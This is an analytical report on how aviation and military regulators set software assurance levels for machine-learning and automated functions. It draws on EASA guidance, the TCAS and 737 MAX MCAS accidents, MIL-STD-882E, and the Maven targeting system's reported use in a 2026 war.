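For now, EASA will accept machine learning only in items at level C or below. If the model learned without labelled examples, the limit is level D. EASA says this is because nobody has much operating experience with its guidance, and there is not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

The limit is stricter for air traffic control. Issue 02 treats software assurance level 2 as equivalent to DAL C when setting out which objectives apply, but it allows DAL C items in aircraft and excludes level 2 software on the ground.

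EASA also restricts a common way of lowering levels. In conventional designs, two sufficiently independent components can share a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Both can then be at level B, or one can be at A and the other as low as C, because a development error in one should not make both fail. Issue 02 allows no such reduction for items inside an AI constituent, which consists of a model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Three networks that vote on an answer inside one constituent would therefore each keep the full level.

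Bezzecchi and colleagues read the ban as ruling out any credit for being part of a larger system. EASA's wording is narrower. It allows a safety analysis to give different levels to different AI constituents, and it does not clearly forbid pairing a level C constituent with conventional software at a higher level. Green Hills Software (2025), which sells operating systems for aircraft, suggests this sort of design, which separates the AI from other software, monitors its output and falls back to a safe default. A monitor could easily reject a cruising altitude above the aircraft's ceiling. Detecting an altitude that is possible but wasteful would be harder, because it requires most of the calculation that the network performs.

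### Turning test results into a probability

A neural network complicates the old division between random hardware failures and design mistakes in software. A fixed network normally gives the same output for the same input, but its designers expect it to be wrong on some share of inputs. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, EASA therefore requires the applicant to derive a conservative probability for each way the AI constituent can fail, which it does not require for ordinary software.

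One method in Issue 02 starts from the network's error on its training data. The applicant then adds a bound on the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the network may do on new data from the conditions it was designed for:

error in operation ≤ error in training + bound on the generalisation gap.

Suppose that an altitude advisor makes four recommendations an hour and that every wrong one counts as a minor failure. Under a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours, it may be wrong at most once in 4,000 recommendations, or 2.5 times in 10,000. If it errs on 1 in 10,000 training cases, and its error rate in operation is higher by at most another 1 in 10,000, the total is at most 2 in 10,000, which meets the limit. Regulators do not require this calculation for minor failures, but they can require it for more severe ones.

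EASA points out that these error rates are averages. If all the advisor's errors occurred with heavy aircraft in hot air, and such flights made up 1% of the total, 1 recommendation in 50 on those flights would be wrong. A network could meet the overall limit and still fail much more often in one part of its operating range. EASA therefore wants applicants to define that range precisely, check that the data cover it, and provide a safe response to inputs outside it.

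The number of tests needed also rises steeply with severity. To show with 95% confidence that the advisor meets the limit for minor failures, its developers would need about 12,000 independent, representative cases without an error. For major failures they would need 1.2 million, and for catastrophic ones 12 billion. Test cases are unusually easy to produce for a cruise advisor, because the algorithm it replaces can calculate a reference answer for any number of simulated flights. The runway system has no such reference, so someone has to collect images in rain, glare and darkness and establish where the aircraft was in each one.

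The nuclear regulators' doubts about quantifying AI failures therefore apply much more to the runway system than to the altitude advisor. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probabilities from machine learning to safety analyses is difficult and needs more research. Paul and colleagues build an argument for three properties rather than relying on a single probability. The requirements must capture what people want the system to do, the system must meet those requirements, and nothing else in it may cause unacceptable harm. The third property is especially hard to show for a neural network because nobody has written down all of its behaviour.

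### A standard and a regulation in preparation

The industry's planned standard for machine learning has a similar limit. Committees of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first release, planned for mid-2026, would cover only levels C and D. The committees, which include regulators, had not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

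The draft adds a second development cycle to the usual one. Engineers first define the network's task, manage its data, and train and verify the model. They then implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because it may behave differently on a small embedded processor than on the powerful machine used for training.

The FAA objects that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and show that the deployed model meets them. This would be a significant change for aviation, where a DAL has mainly governed how people develop software. The FAA has a good case, because careful development cannot by itself show that a network learned the right thing. But the measurements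 depend on the test data, so regulators would still have to examine how developers chose that data.

EASA's main worry was that the standard would arrive too late for its own rules. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and is partly meant to meet EASA's duties under the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, which corresponds to AI levels 1 and 2. Ryan reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. In the meantime, European applicants can agree special conditions with EASA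 case by case, much as Collins did with the FAA.

### Credit for the accidents a system prevents

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge).

The proposal may also change how EASA assigns assurance levels. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online essay about the proposal's opening chapters, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required level reduced by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, the level could not fall below a fixed minimum, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The essay is the only source for these details, which EASA's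 announcement does not mention.

The argument for such a credit is that a hazard assessment counts the accidents a system could cause but not those it could prevent. Suppose a runway warning system would prevent eight collisions in every 100 million flights, and its false alarms would cause one. If developing it to a lower assurance level doubled the accidents it caused to two, it would still prevent six more than it caused. If the higher level made it too expensive to build, all eight collisions would happen. EASA writes that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, including improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

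The FAA also set a precedent for small aircraft in 2014, when it simplified the approval of angle-of-attack indicators, which warn pilots of an approaching stall. It accepted less evidence for each device so that more owners would install one. But the indicators could only supplement the required instruments, so a pilot whose indicator failed was in much the same position as a pilot without one.

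The most serious objection is that the applicant needs good evidence to prove the benefit, but a lower assurance level reduces the evidence required. In the runway example, the claim that harm would only double is a guess. If it rose eightfold, the benefit would be gone, and less rigorous development would make the mistake harder to discover. According to the essay, EASA would also let systems run in "shadow operations", gathering real data without affecting the flight. This could show how often a warning would have been right, but not whether pilots would obey it or look out of the window less once they relied on it.

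A second objection is that the benefit comes from preventing collisions, so conventional software that prevented as many would deserve the same credit. If only AI qualified, a manufacturer could obtain a lower assurance level by choosing a technology that is harder to verify. That would also be hard to reconcile with EASA's statement in September 2026 that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

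A credit could still be reasonable if it relaxed only requirements unrelated to the claimed benefit. An applicant might be allowed to skip some independent document reviews, but not accuracy tests, data checks or in-service monitoring. A credit would be hard to defend for the altitude advisor, because its main benefit is saving fuel and its assurance level is already near the lowest.

### Language models and tools on the ground

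According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would also make it possible to use ready-made large language models. The essay mentions strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance, but it does not say at which assurance levels these models could be used.

The rest of EASA's approach would place strict limits on language models. A small altitude network takes a few numbers, such as weight, wind and temperature, and its developers can state the permitted range of each, whereas a language model accepts any sentence. Issue 02 notes that checking whether inputs lie within the design range is much harder for language and images than for simple sensor data. An avionics company that buys a ready-made model also has little control over its training data, and much of the evidence EASA's guidance requires concerns that data. The company could restrict the model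 to a narrow task and test it thoroughly there, but it would lack much of the evidence about how the model was made.

Many such models are more likely to be used in offices than in cockpits. Under EASA's rule for AI tools used by airlines, manufacturers and other approved organisations, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Qualification is the formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C has long applied much the same principle to conventional software tools.

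Suppose an airline's planning office uses an AI tool to choose cruising altitudes before departure. If approved software then recalculates the fuel and maximum altitude for every plan, and a dispatcher rejects any plan that fails, the tool may not need to be qualified for those two purposes. If the software checks only the maximum altitude, the airline is relying on the AI for the fuel figure. A second AI model trained on the same flights would be a poor substitute for the approved software, because it could have learned the same mistakes.

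Full verification is harder when the tool's job is to find things, as with the nuclear plant's weld images. Ryan also describes a system that analyses aviation safety reports. If an airline does not want its analysts to read every report, it has to rely on the tool, so the tool needs qualification.

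## Two aircraft systems classified by what the pilot was expected to do: TCAS and MCAS

In three airline crashes, pilots did not respond to a system as its designers expected. In one, a crew overrode TCAS, which only gives instructions. In the other two, the crews failed to stop MCAS, which moved a control surface by itself. Neither system uses AI, but both can be used to test the claim that a function needs a lower assurance level, or none, if a person can always override it.

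### An advisor that pilots must obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is an airliner's last defence against a mid-air collision. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) describes two kinds of output. A traffic advisory, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, shows the pilots where the other aircraft is. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before that point and gives them a vertical manoeuvre to fly, such as a climb at a certain rate. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so their manoeuvres do not conflict.

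In a standard installation, TCAS only advises, and a pilot must move the controls to act on its advice. FAA guidance describes it as a supplement to the pilot, who keeps primary responsibility for avoiding collisions. Yet the same guidance classifies it as a hazardous failure condition if the software gives an incorrect resolution advisory, or none when one is needed, so the software must meet development assurance level B. EASA's equipment standard, *ETSO-C119c* (2009), also classifies failure of the function as hazardous.

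A simpler system, TCAS I, issues only traffic advisories. EASA's *ETSO-C118a* (2018) classifies misleading information from it as major, one class lower. Both systems locate other aircraft from transponder signals, and both can mislead a crew about where the danger is. The classes differ because of what the crew does next. EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 8* (2011), which answers comments on the agency's TCAS II guidance, says that crews should not take avoiding action on a traffic advisory. They must manoeuvre at once on a resolution advisory.

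Pilots can do little to contain a wrong resolution advisory. TCAS is designed for them to respond within about five seconds. At night or in cloud they may not see the other aircraft, and even in clear air they find it hard to judge its height. They mostly pass the command on to the controls, which is a good reason to grade the advisory system almost as strictly as one that moves the controls itself.

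Level A would be hard to justify, because a resolution advisory matters only when other safeguards have failed to keep two aircraft far enough apart. The FAA lets manufacturers assume one potential threat every 10 flight hours near airports and one every 200 hours en route. Like EASA's *AMC 20-15* (2011), it allows equipment failures to cause an incorrect advisory once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 en route. Multiplying these rates by the chance of a potential threat in the same hour gives 1 in 100,000 near airports and 1 in 20 million en route. Only the en route figure is within the usual limit for a hazardous failure, 1 in 10 million.

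Eurocopter, a helicopter maker, noticed that the probabilities and the classification did not match. It asked EASA whether a misleading advisory no longer counted as hazardous, even though pilots have to follow it. EASA replied that the probabilities cover the whole installation, including its sensors, while the classification covers only the TCAS equipment. It also called the system a "safety net" that is not essential for safety in flight.

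This reply is only partly convincing. Pilots obey a wrong instruction in the same way whether the fault is in the computer or in an altitude sensor. The safety-net argument works for a missing advisory, which leaves the crew no worse off than without TCAS, but an incorrect advisory can send an aircraft towards traffic it would otherwise have missed.

Garmin, which makes avionics, raised the opposite objection. In comments that EASA published, it argued that a fixed class for the equipment ignores whatever might reduce the effects of a failure in a particular aircraft. The argument is sound in general, but it would make little difference for TCAS II unless the aircraft had something that could reveal a wrong instruction within five seconds.

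### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS instructed its crew to climb, while the 757's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The controller, who did not know about either TCAS instruction, told the Tupolev again to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the 757's crew followed TCAS, and the two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

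The Tupolev's crew had the authority to override TCAS and used it. They also had information from the controller, but it was worse than what TCAS gave them. His radar picture refreshed only every few seconds, and he told them the wrong direction for the other aircraft. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an online aviation safety article, explains why it is easy to make the mistake of trusting the controller over TCAS. A pilot may assume that the controller sees the whole situation and has the better solution, but the controller learns of a resolution advisory only when a pilot reports it.

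German investigators found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. In a letter, ICAO (2022) repeated that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, and that a controller must not try to change the flight path once a pilot has reported one.

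The new rule removed most of the pilot's discretion because exercising it had proved more dangerous than following TCAS. The rule also left no basis for crediting the pilot as a check on TCAS. TCAS therefore has to be right nearly every time, which is consistent with level B.

The designers also stopped relying on pilots to follow every instruction correctly. *TCAS II version 7.1*, another online article, describes two problems with the previous version. Many pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, so the new version says "Level off, level off". The old version also sometimes failed to reverse its instructions when the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height and one crew was following a controller or what it could see instead of TCAS. The new version can reverse them in that situation, which could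 have prevented the Überlingen collision.

These flaws affected many aircraft at once because the FAA requires every manufacturer to use exactly the same collision-avoidance logic. Two units can coordinate only if they follow the same rules. Level B evidence shows that a manufacturer has implemented the logic correctly, but it could not show that pilots would understand the words or that both crews would comply.

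### A moving stabiliser classified as major

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was an actuating function. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control columns. If the measured angle was still too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

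According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the control column, and then correct the movement with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, it expected them to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

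The assumed reaction time was four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), traces this number to FAA instructions for test pilots, who often allow one second to recognise a fault and three to react. JATR, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that manufacturers seemed to have used this flight-test rule to predict how quickly airline crews would react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over 1 degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

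JATR found no studies that supported the four seconds. The three-second reaction time went back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers could assume a recognition time of one second without justifying it, and had to justify only shorter times.

This classification implicitly relied very heavily on pilots responding correctly. Suppose that a false reading activates MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the major class allows, and that the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails to respond correctly. To meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, crews could fail at most 1 time in 10,000. If crews were credited only with the tenfold risk reduction that HSE normally allows for a plant operator, a false activation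 could occur at most once in 100 million flight hours.

No single sensor could plausibly meet such a limit, but MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. A major classification allowed this, but a catastrophic one would not have, because no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. JATR found that MCAS did not compare the sensors and had no limit on its authority that matched its hazard class. Boeing had treated pilot action as a primary safeguard before considering whether to remove the hazard by design, contrary to its own instructions.

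Boeing claimed another credit for less common flight conditions, where it classified the failure as hazardous. It multiplied the probability of failure by the chance of being in those conditions, which it took as 1 in 1,000. The system could then fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of 1 in 10 million. According to JATR, this was not standard practice, and the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

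Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but according to the NTSB, it simulated only the stabiliser's movement and not the sensor fault that could cause it. That fault would also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to deal with, without the other confusing warnings an airline crew would face.

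Boeing's analysis of multiple failures considered the angle-of-attack sensors only in the worst case, in which one failed and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added the system. JATR points out that the analysis therefore missed how dangerous a single false reading had become. Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds during flight testing without updating the safety assessment, because it regarded high speed as the critical case.

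### Three flights with the same fault

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, the captain's stick shaker vibrated throughout the flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew eventually turned off the stabiliser motor and flew on using the manual trim wheel. Indonesian investigators reported that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, had helped the crew.

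A different crew flew the aircraft next, on 29 October. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, according to the NTSB. The pilots countered each activation with their trim switches, but they did not turn off the motor and did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. This crew had more information than the first, because after the first crash the FAA had issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms and the procedure. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was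 working again, which suggests that they had turned the motor back on. They trimmed briefly, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down. All 157 people on board died.

On all three flights, the first MCAS movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds, more than twice the assumed reaction time. The Ethiopian captain began to counter it about 12 seconds after it started. At 0.27 degrees a second, a nine-second movement turns the stabiliser by about 2.4 degrees. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single activation, because it expected pilots to restore the trim fully after each one.

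Even the manual backup depended on a quick response. JATR explains that the trim wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and gets further out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce these forces, and the training syllabus did not specifically cover how they grew with speed. Boeing had also removed a description of MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016, so the Lion Air crews could not have recognised the system by name.

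### What regulators changed

The FAA began reclassifying faults before the aircraft returned to service. In simulator tests in June 2019, FAA pilots tried to recover from another fault, in which a flight control computer moved the stabiliser. According to an August 2019 report in *The Seattle Times*, the pilots took too long to recover and the FAA reclassified the fault as catastrophic. Boeing then redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other.

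FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser among the safety issues in its review of the 737 MAX. The revised system compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it also required simulator training for pilots. These changes made the system less dependent on pilots and prepared them better for the failures they might still have to handle.

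The NTSB thought the problem went beyond one model. It recommended that manufacturers of all US-certified large aeroplanes recheck any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to unwanted control movements. The manufacturers would have to consider every alert that might accompany the failure, then change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and to write those methods into its rules.

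The NTSB can only make recommendations, but Congress made part of this agenda law in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. It also directed the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times, and to require manufacturers to update those assessments as the design changes. In August 2024, the FAA completed a revision of its general system safety rule that JATR had urged it to speed up. The revision does not by itself supply the missing evidence about pilots.

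### When the power to override deserves credit

Neither JATR nor the NTSB wanted hazard assessments to stop taking credit for pilots' responses. JATR attributes aviation's safety record to human capabilities, and the first Lion Air crew to face the fault landed safely. The NTSB later criticised Ethiopia's final accident report for paying too little attention to the crew's performance. That criticism is reasonable, because a poor design and a poor response can both contribute to a crash. But a hazard assessment has to predict how ordinary crews will behave, including those who perform badly.

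JATR would grant the credit only if designers first tried to remove the hazard or limit it by technical means. For each failure, they would then have to justify the recognition and reaction times they assume with all the associated alerts present, and test what happens if pilots do not respond as expected. JATR also wants the FAA to re-examine every major hazard that depends mainly on crew action, in case it could be catastrophic. It recommends including ordinary airline crews with a range of experience when the FAA assesses training outside the aircraft, because test pilots do not represent them.

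The TCAS and MCAS cases suggest that a person's power to override a machine should count as credit towards a lower assurance level only if that person has enough time, independent information and practice in disagreeing with the machine. Three crashes cannot establish how often people will succeed under these conditions, but they show that the formal division of work between person and machine is a poor substitute for checking whether the conditions are met. TCAS II only advises pilots, but they have almost no basis for rejecting its instructions. Boeing gave pilots a great deal of credit even though MCAS acted by itself.

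The available time has to cover the whole correction. Four seconds might have been enough to press a switch, but with MCAS, pilots had to notice the movement among other alerts, identify the cause, restore the trim and turn off the motor in the right order.

Independent information used to check an automated system has to remain reliable despite the fault that makes the system wrong. The false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker and disturbed the captain's airspeed and altitude displays, which made the pilots' task harder. The information also has to be good enough to justify an override. At Überlingen, the controller was independent of TCAS but did not know which instructions it had given the two crews.

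Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong and the person must work out why. A runaway-stabiliser drill teaches pilots which switches to use, but it is less useful if the instructor has already named the fault. Airlines sensibly train pilots to obey TCAS II, so they cannot also count on those pilots to detect a wrong instruction in the few seconds before they follow it.

By this test, the Collins altitude advisor's low assurance level is justified, but the network would need a new assessment if it began to recommend urgent climbs.

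Whether a system advises or acts still matters in one respect, because a system that acts can make the situation worse while the pilot hesitates. Advice doesn't change what the aircraft does until the pilot follows it, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser, and each second made the correction harder. A function that acts directly therefore needs limits on how fast and how far it can act, so that people have as much time to intervene as the safety assessment assumes.

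## Weapons software: the US military standard that grades control authority

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by how bad an accident could be and, on a separate scale, by how much control the software has over whether it happens. Aviation instead includes the pilots' expected response in the severity class. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, call the control scale a unique feature of the military standard.

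Under the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), analysts rate most military hazards by severity and probability. For software, they replace probability with how much control the software has. The standard explains that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data.

### Five categories of control

The software control category runs from 1, for software with the most control, to 5, for software with none. It covers both software that operates hardware and software that only informs people.

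| Category | Software that operates hardware | Software that informs people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | acts with no possibility of a planned intervention to prevent the accident | |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | acts, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in | tells an operator to take a set action immediately |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards | informs critical decisions, with several redundant, independent safeguards |
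| 4. Influential | | informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | has no control over hardware that matters for safety | gives no information that matters for safety |

Software that advises an operator can rank as high as software with direct control. Category 2 includes software that "displays safety-significant information requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action". An example would be a display that tells a ship's crew to flood an overheating ammunition store. If the display fails, the crew does nothing and the store explodes. TCAS II would probably belong here too, since pilots must fly its manoeuvre at once. Category 4 is for "information of a safety-related nature used to make decisions" that "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap", the standard's word for an accident.

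The word "safety-related" restricts category 4 more than it seems to. The standard uses it only for things whose worst outcome is a minor injury or a modest loss, and calls anything worse "safety-critical". Read strictly, category 4 excludes information that could get someone killed, although the standard still has a grade for category 4 software whose failure could kill. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), by the US Navy engineers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, reads it the same way. It says that if a failure could be catastrophic, category 3 is the best category available to software that provides safety-critical information.

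### From control to rigour

The control category and the severity together give a software criticality index, which is the standard's assurance level.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A mishap is catastrophic if it causes even one death or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, and marginal if it could make someone miss a day of work. The index then sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum work the developers must do.

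| Index | Analysis | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | requirements, architecture, design and code | in-depth, specific to safety |
| 2 | requirements, architecture and design | in-depth, specific to safety |
| 3 | requirements and architecture | in-depth, specific to safety |
| 4 | none | specific to safety |
| 5 | none, once safety engineers confirm that the software does not affect safety | none |

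For a catastrophic hazard, the index is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 for categories 1 through 5. Categories 1 and 2 share the strictest grade, so when someone could die, leaving time for an independent mechanism to step in does not make the grade less strict. Category 3, which requires redundant safeguards, is the first with a less strict grade, and the difference is only one step.

If developers do not complete the required work, the program manager receives a documented risk, rated high for index 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. The standard does not ban the software, and the manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment for someone with the authority to accept the risk. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

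This is more permissive than EASA's level C limit for machine learning. A neural network whose code nobody can meaningfully analyse could still enter service as an accepted high risk. The procedure at least requires a named official to take responsibility, but in wartime that official may be under pressure to field the system quickly.

### Whether a mistaken strike is a mishap

All of this applies only to mishaps, and MIL-STD-882E does not clearly cover a strike ordered on the wrong target. It defines a mishap as an event or series of events "resulting in unintentional death", among other harms, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to "an unplanned event". A missile that explodes in storage fits both definitions. If an officer attacks a school believing it is a headquarters, the children's deaths are unintentional, but the strike is planned.

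A Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm required the standard's September 2023 amendment, known as Change 1, according to Hales (2023) in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The amended standard defines civilian harm, which includes civilian deaths and injuries from military operations, and adds civilian-harm requirements to its examples of what a programme must identify and document. The changes that Hales lists do not alter the definition of a mishap. The plan asked for features such as a way to abort after launch and an adjustable explosive yield, which could limit the damage from a bad choice of target but would not prevent that choice from being made.

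Some practitioners take the broader view. Nagy and colleagues analyse a fictional system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person, and they count delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. Their list of stakeholders in such systems includes a civilian victim who wants to be safe in the battle space. The broader view seems better, because if a deliberate launch kills people nobody meant to attack, their deaths are still unintentional.

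But even on this reading, the procedure for accepting risk leaves out civilians who live near a target, though they would bear that risk. The user representative speaks either for the system's military users or for the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk.

### A targeting aid classified twice

Suppose an AI system reads satellite images and intelligence reports to recommend targets, and a reviewer must approve each target before a strike. If a mistaken strike counts as a mishap, its severity is catastrophic.

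In one version, the reviewer gets 10 recommendations a day and has recent images from a source that the AI does not use. Conventional software compares each location with a list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and a second officer checks the result. The aid informs a critical decision and has several independent safeguards, so it belongs in category 3 and gets index 2.

The strict meaning of "safety-related" rules out category 4 here, though the system's developers might argue for it because a reviewer who does nothing causes no strike. Their argument would put almost every system that recommends an attack in category 4, however dangerous its advice. The category's wording also suits a display that might fail to warn of danger better than one that might recommend something harmful.

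In the other version, the software is the same, but one reviewer gets 400 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, or one every 108 seconds, and sees only the AI's own summary of the evidence. This version lacks the redundant sources that category 3 requires, as well as the time and the independent mechanism that category 2 requires, so category 1 fits best. The developers could argue for category 2 because the reviewer can reject a target, but the index is 1 in either case.

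The index has moved by only one step, which adds analysis of the code. This makes ordinary software more costly to develop, but Nagy and colleagues think the full work for index 1 would probably be impossible for a learned model, because existing methods cannot analyse a trained network and even a small one has too many possible inputs to test them all.

The index also understates how much the risk has grown. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, that the first reviewer catches nine out of ten errors, and that the second catches one in four. The first version leads to one mistaken strike every 100 days and the second to three a day, 300 times as many. Weaker review multiplies the number of mistaken strikes by 7.5, and the larger number of recommendations multiplies it by another 40. The control category can reflect the weaker review, but the matrix omits the number of recommendations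 because the department took probability out of the calculation.

The standard does require a programme to look for new hazards when the users or missions change, and a sharp rise in the number of targets should count as such a change. Its categories also take account of whether the reviewer has time and independent information, but not whether the reviewer has practised disagreeing with the machine, which is the remaining condition suggested by TCAS and MCAS.

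### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The US military used a system of this kind, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), writes that Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and that it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. That is roughly 400 a day after the first day.

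These numbers alone do not show that the reviewers were overloaded. Forty reviewers could split 400 targets, ten each, as in the first version of the targeting aid, and planners may have prepared many targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Their account is closer to the second version, but it is a general impression and not a record of how reviewers worked.

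The most disputed case is a US strike on a school in the town of Minab on the first day of the war. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed the deaths of 123 children partly on faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven. The French technology site Developpez.com summarises the report in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. In the strongly partisan newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) says that Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an unreleased internal review. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

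Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to the Outlook India article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Next Web reported his remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

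These accounts may all be true. Software that correctly processes an old photograph has no fault in the ordinary sense, but the function of identifying a military target has still failed. A hazard analysis would have to cover the whole function, including the age of its data. Amodei's point about the final decision does not settle the control category, because a human makes that decision in both versions of the targeting aid. Investigators would need to know what the reviewers could see besides Maven's output, how long they spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

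### Rigour for learned models

Nagy and colleagues recommend addressing the problem of index 1 by giving the AI less control. They advise developers to aim for category 3 whenever a failure could be catastrophic, so that the code analysis isn't required. They admit this is harder with AI, because the AI is often the only part of a system that examines the data.

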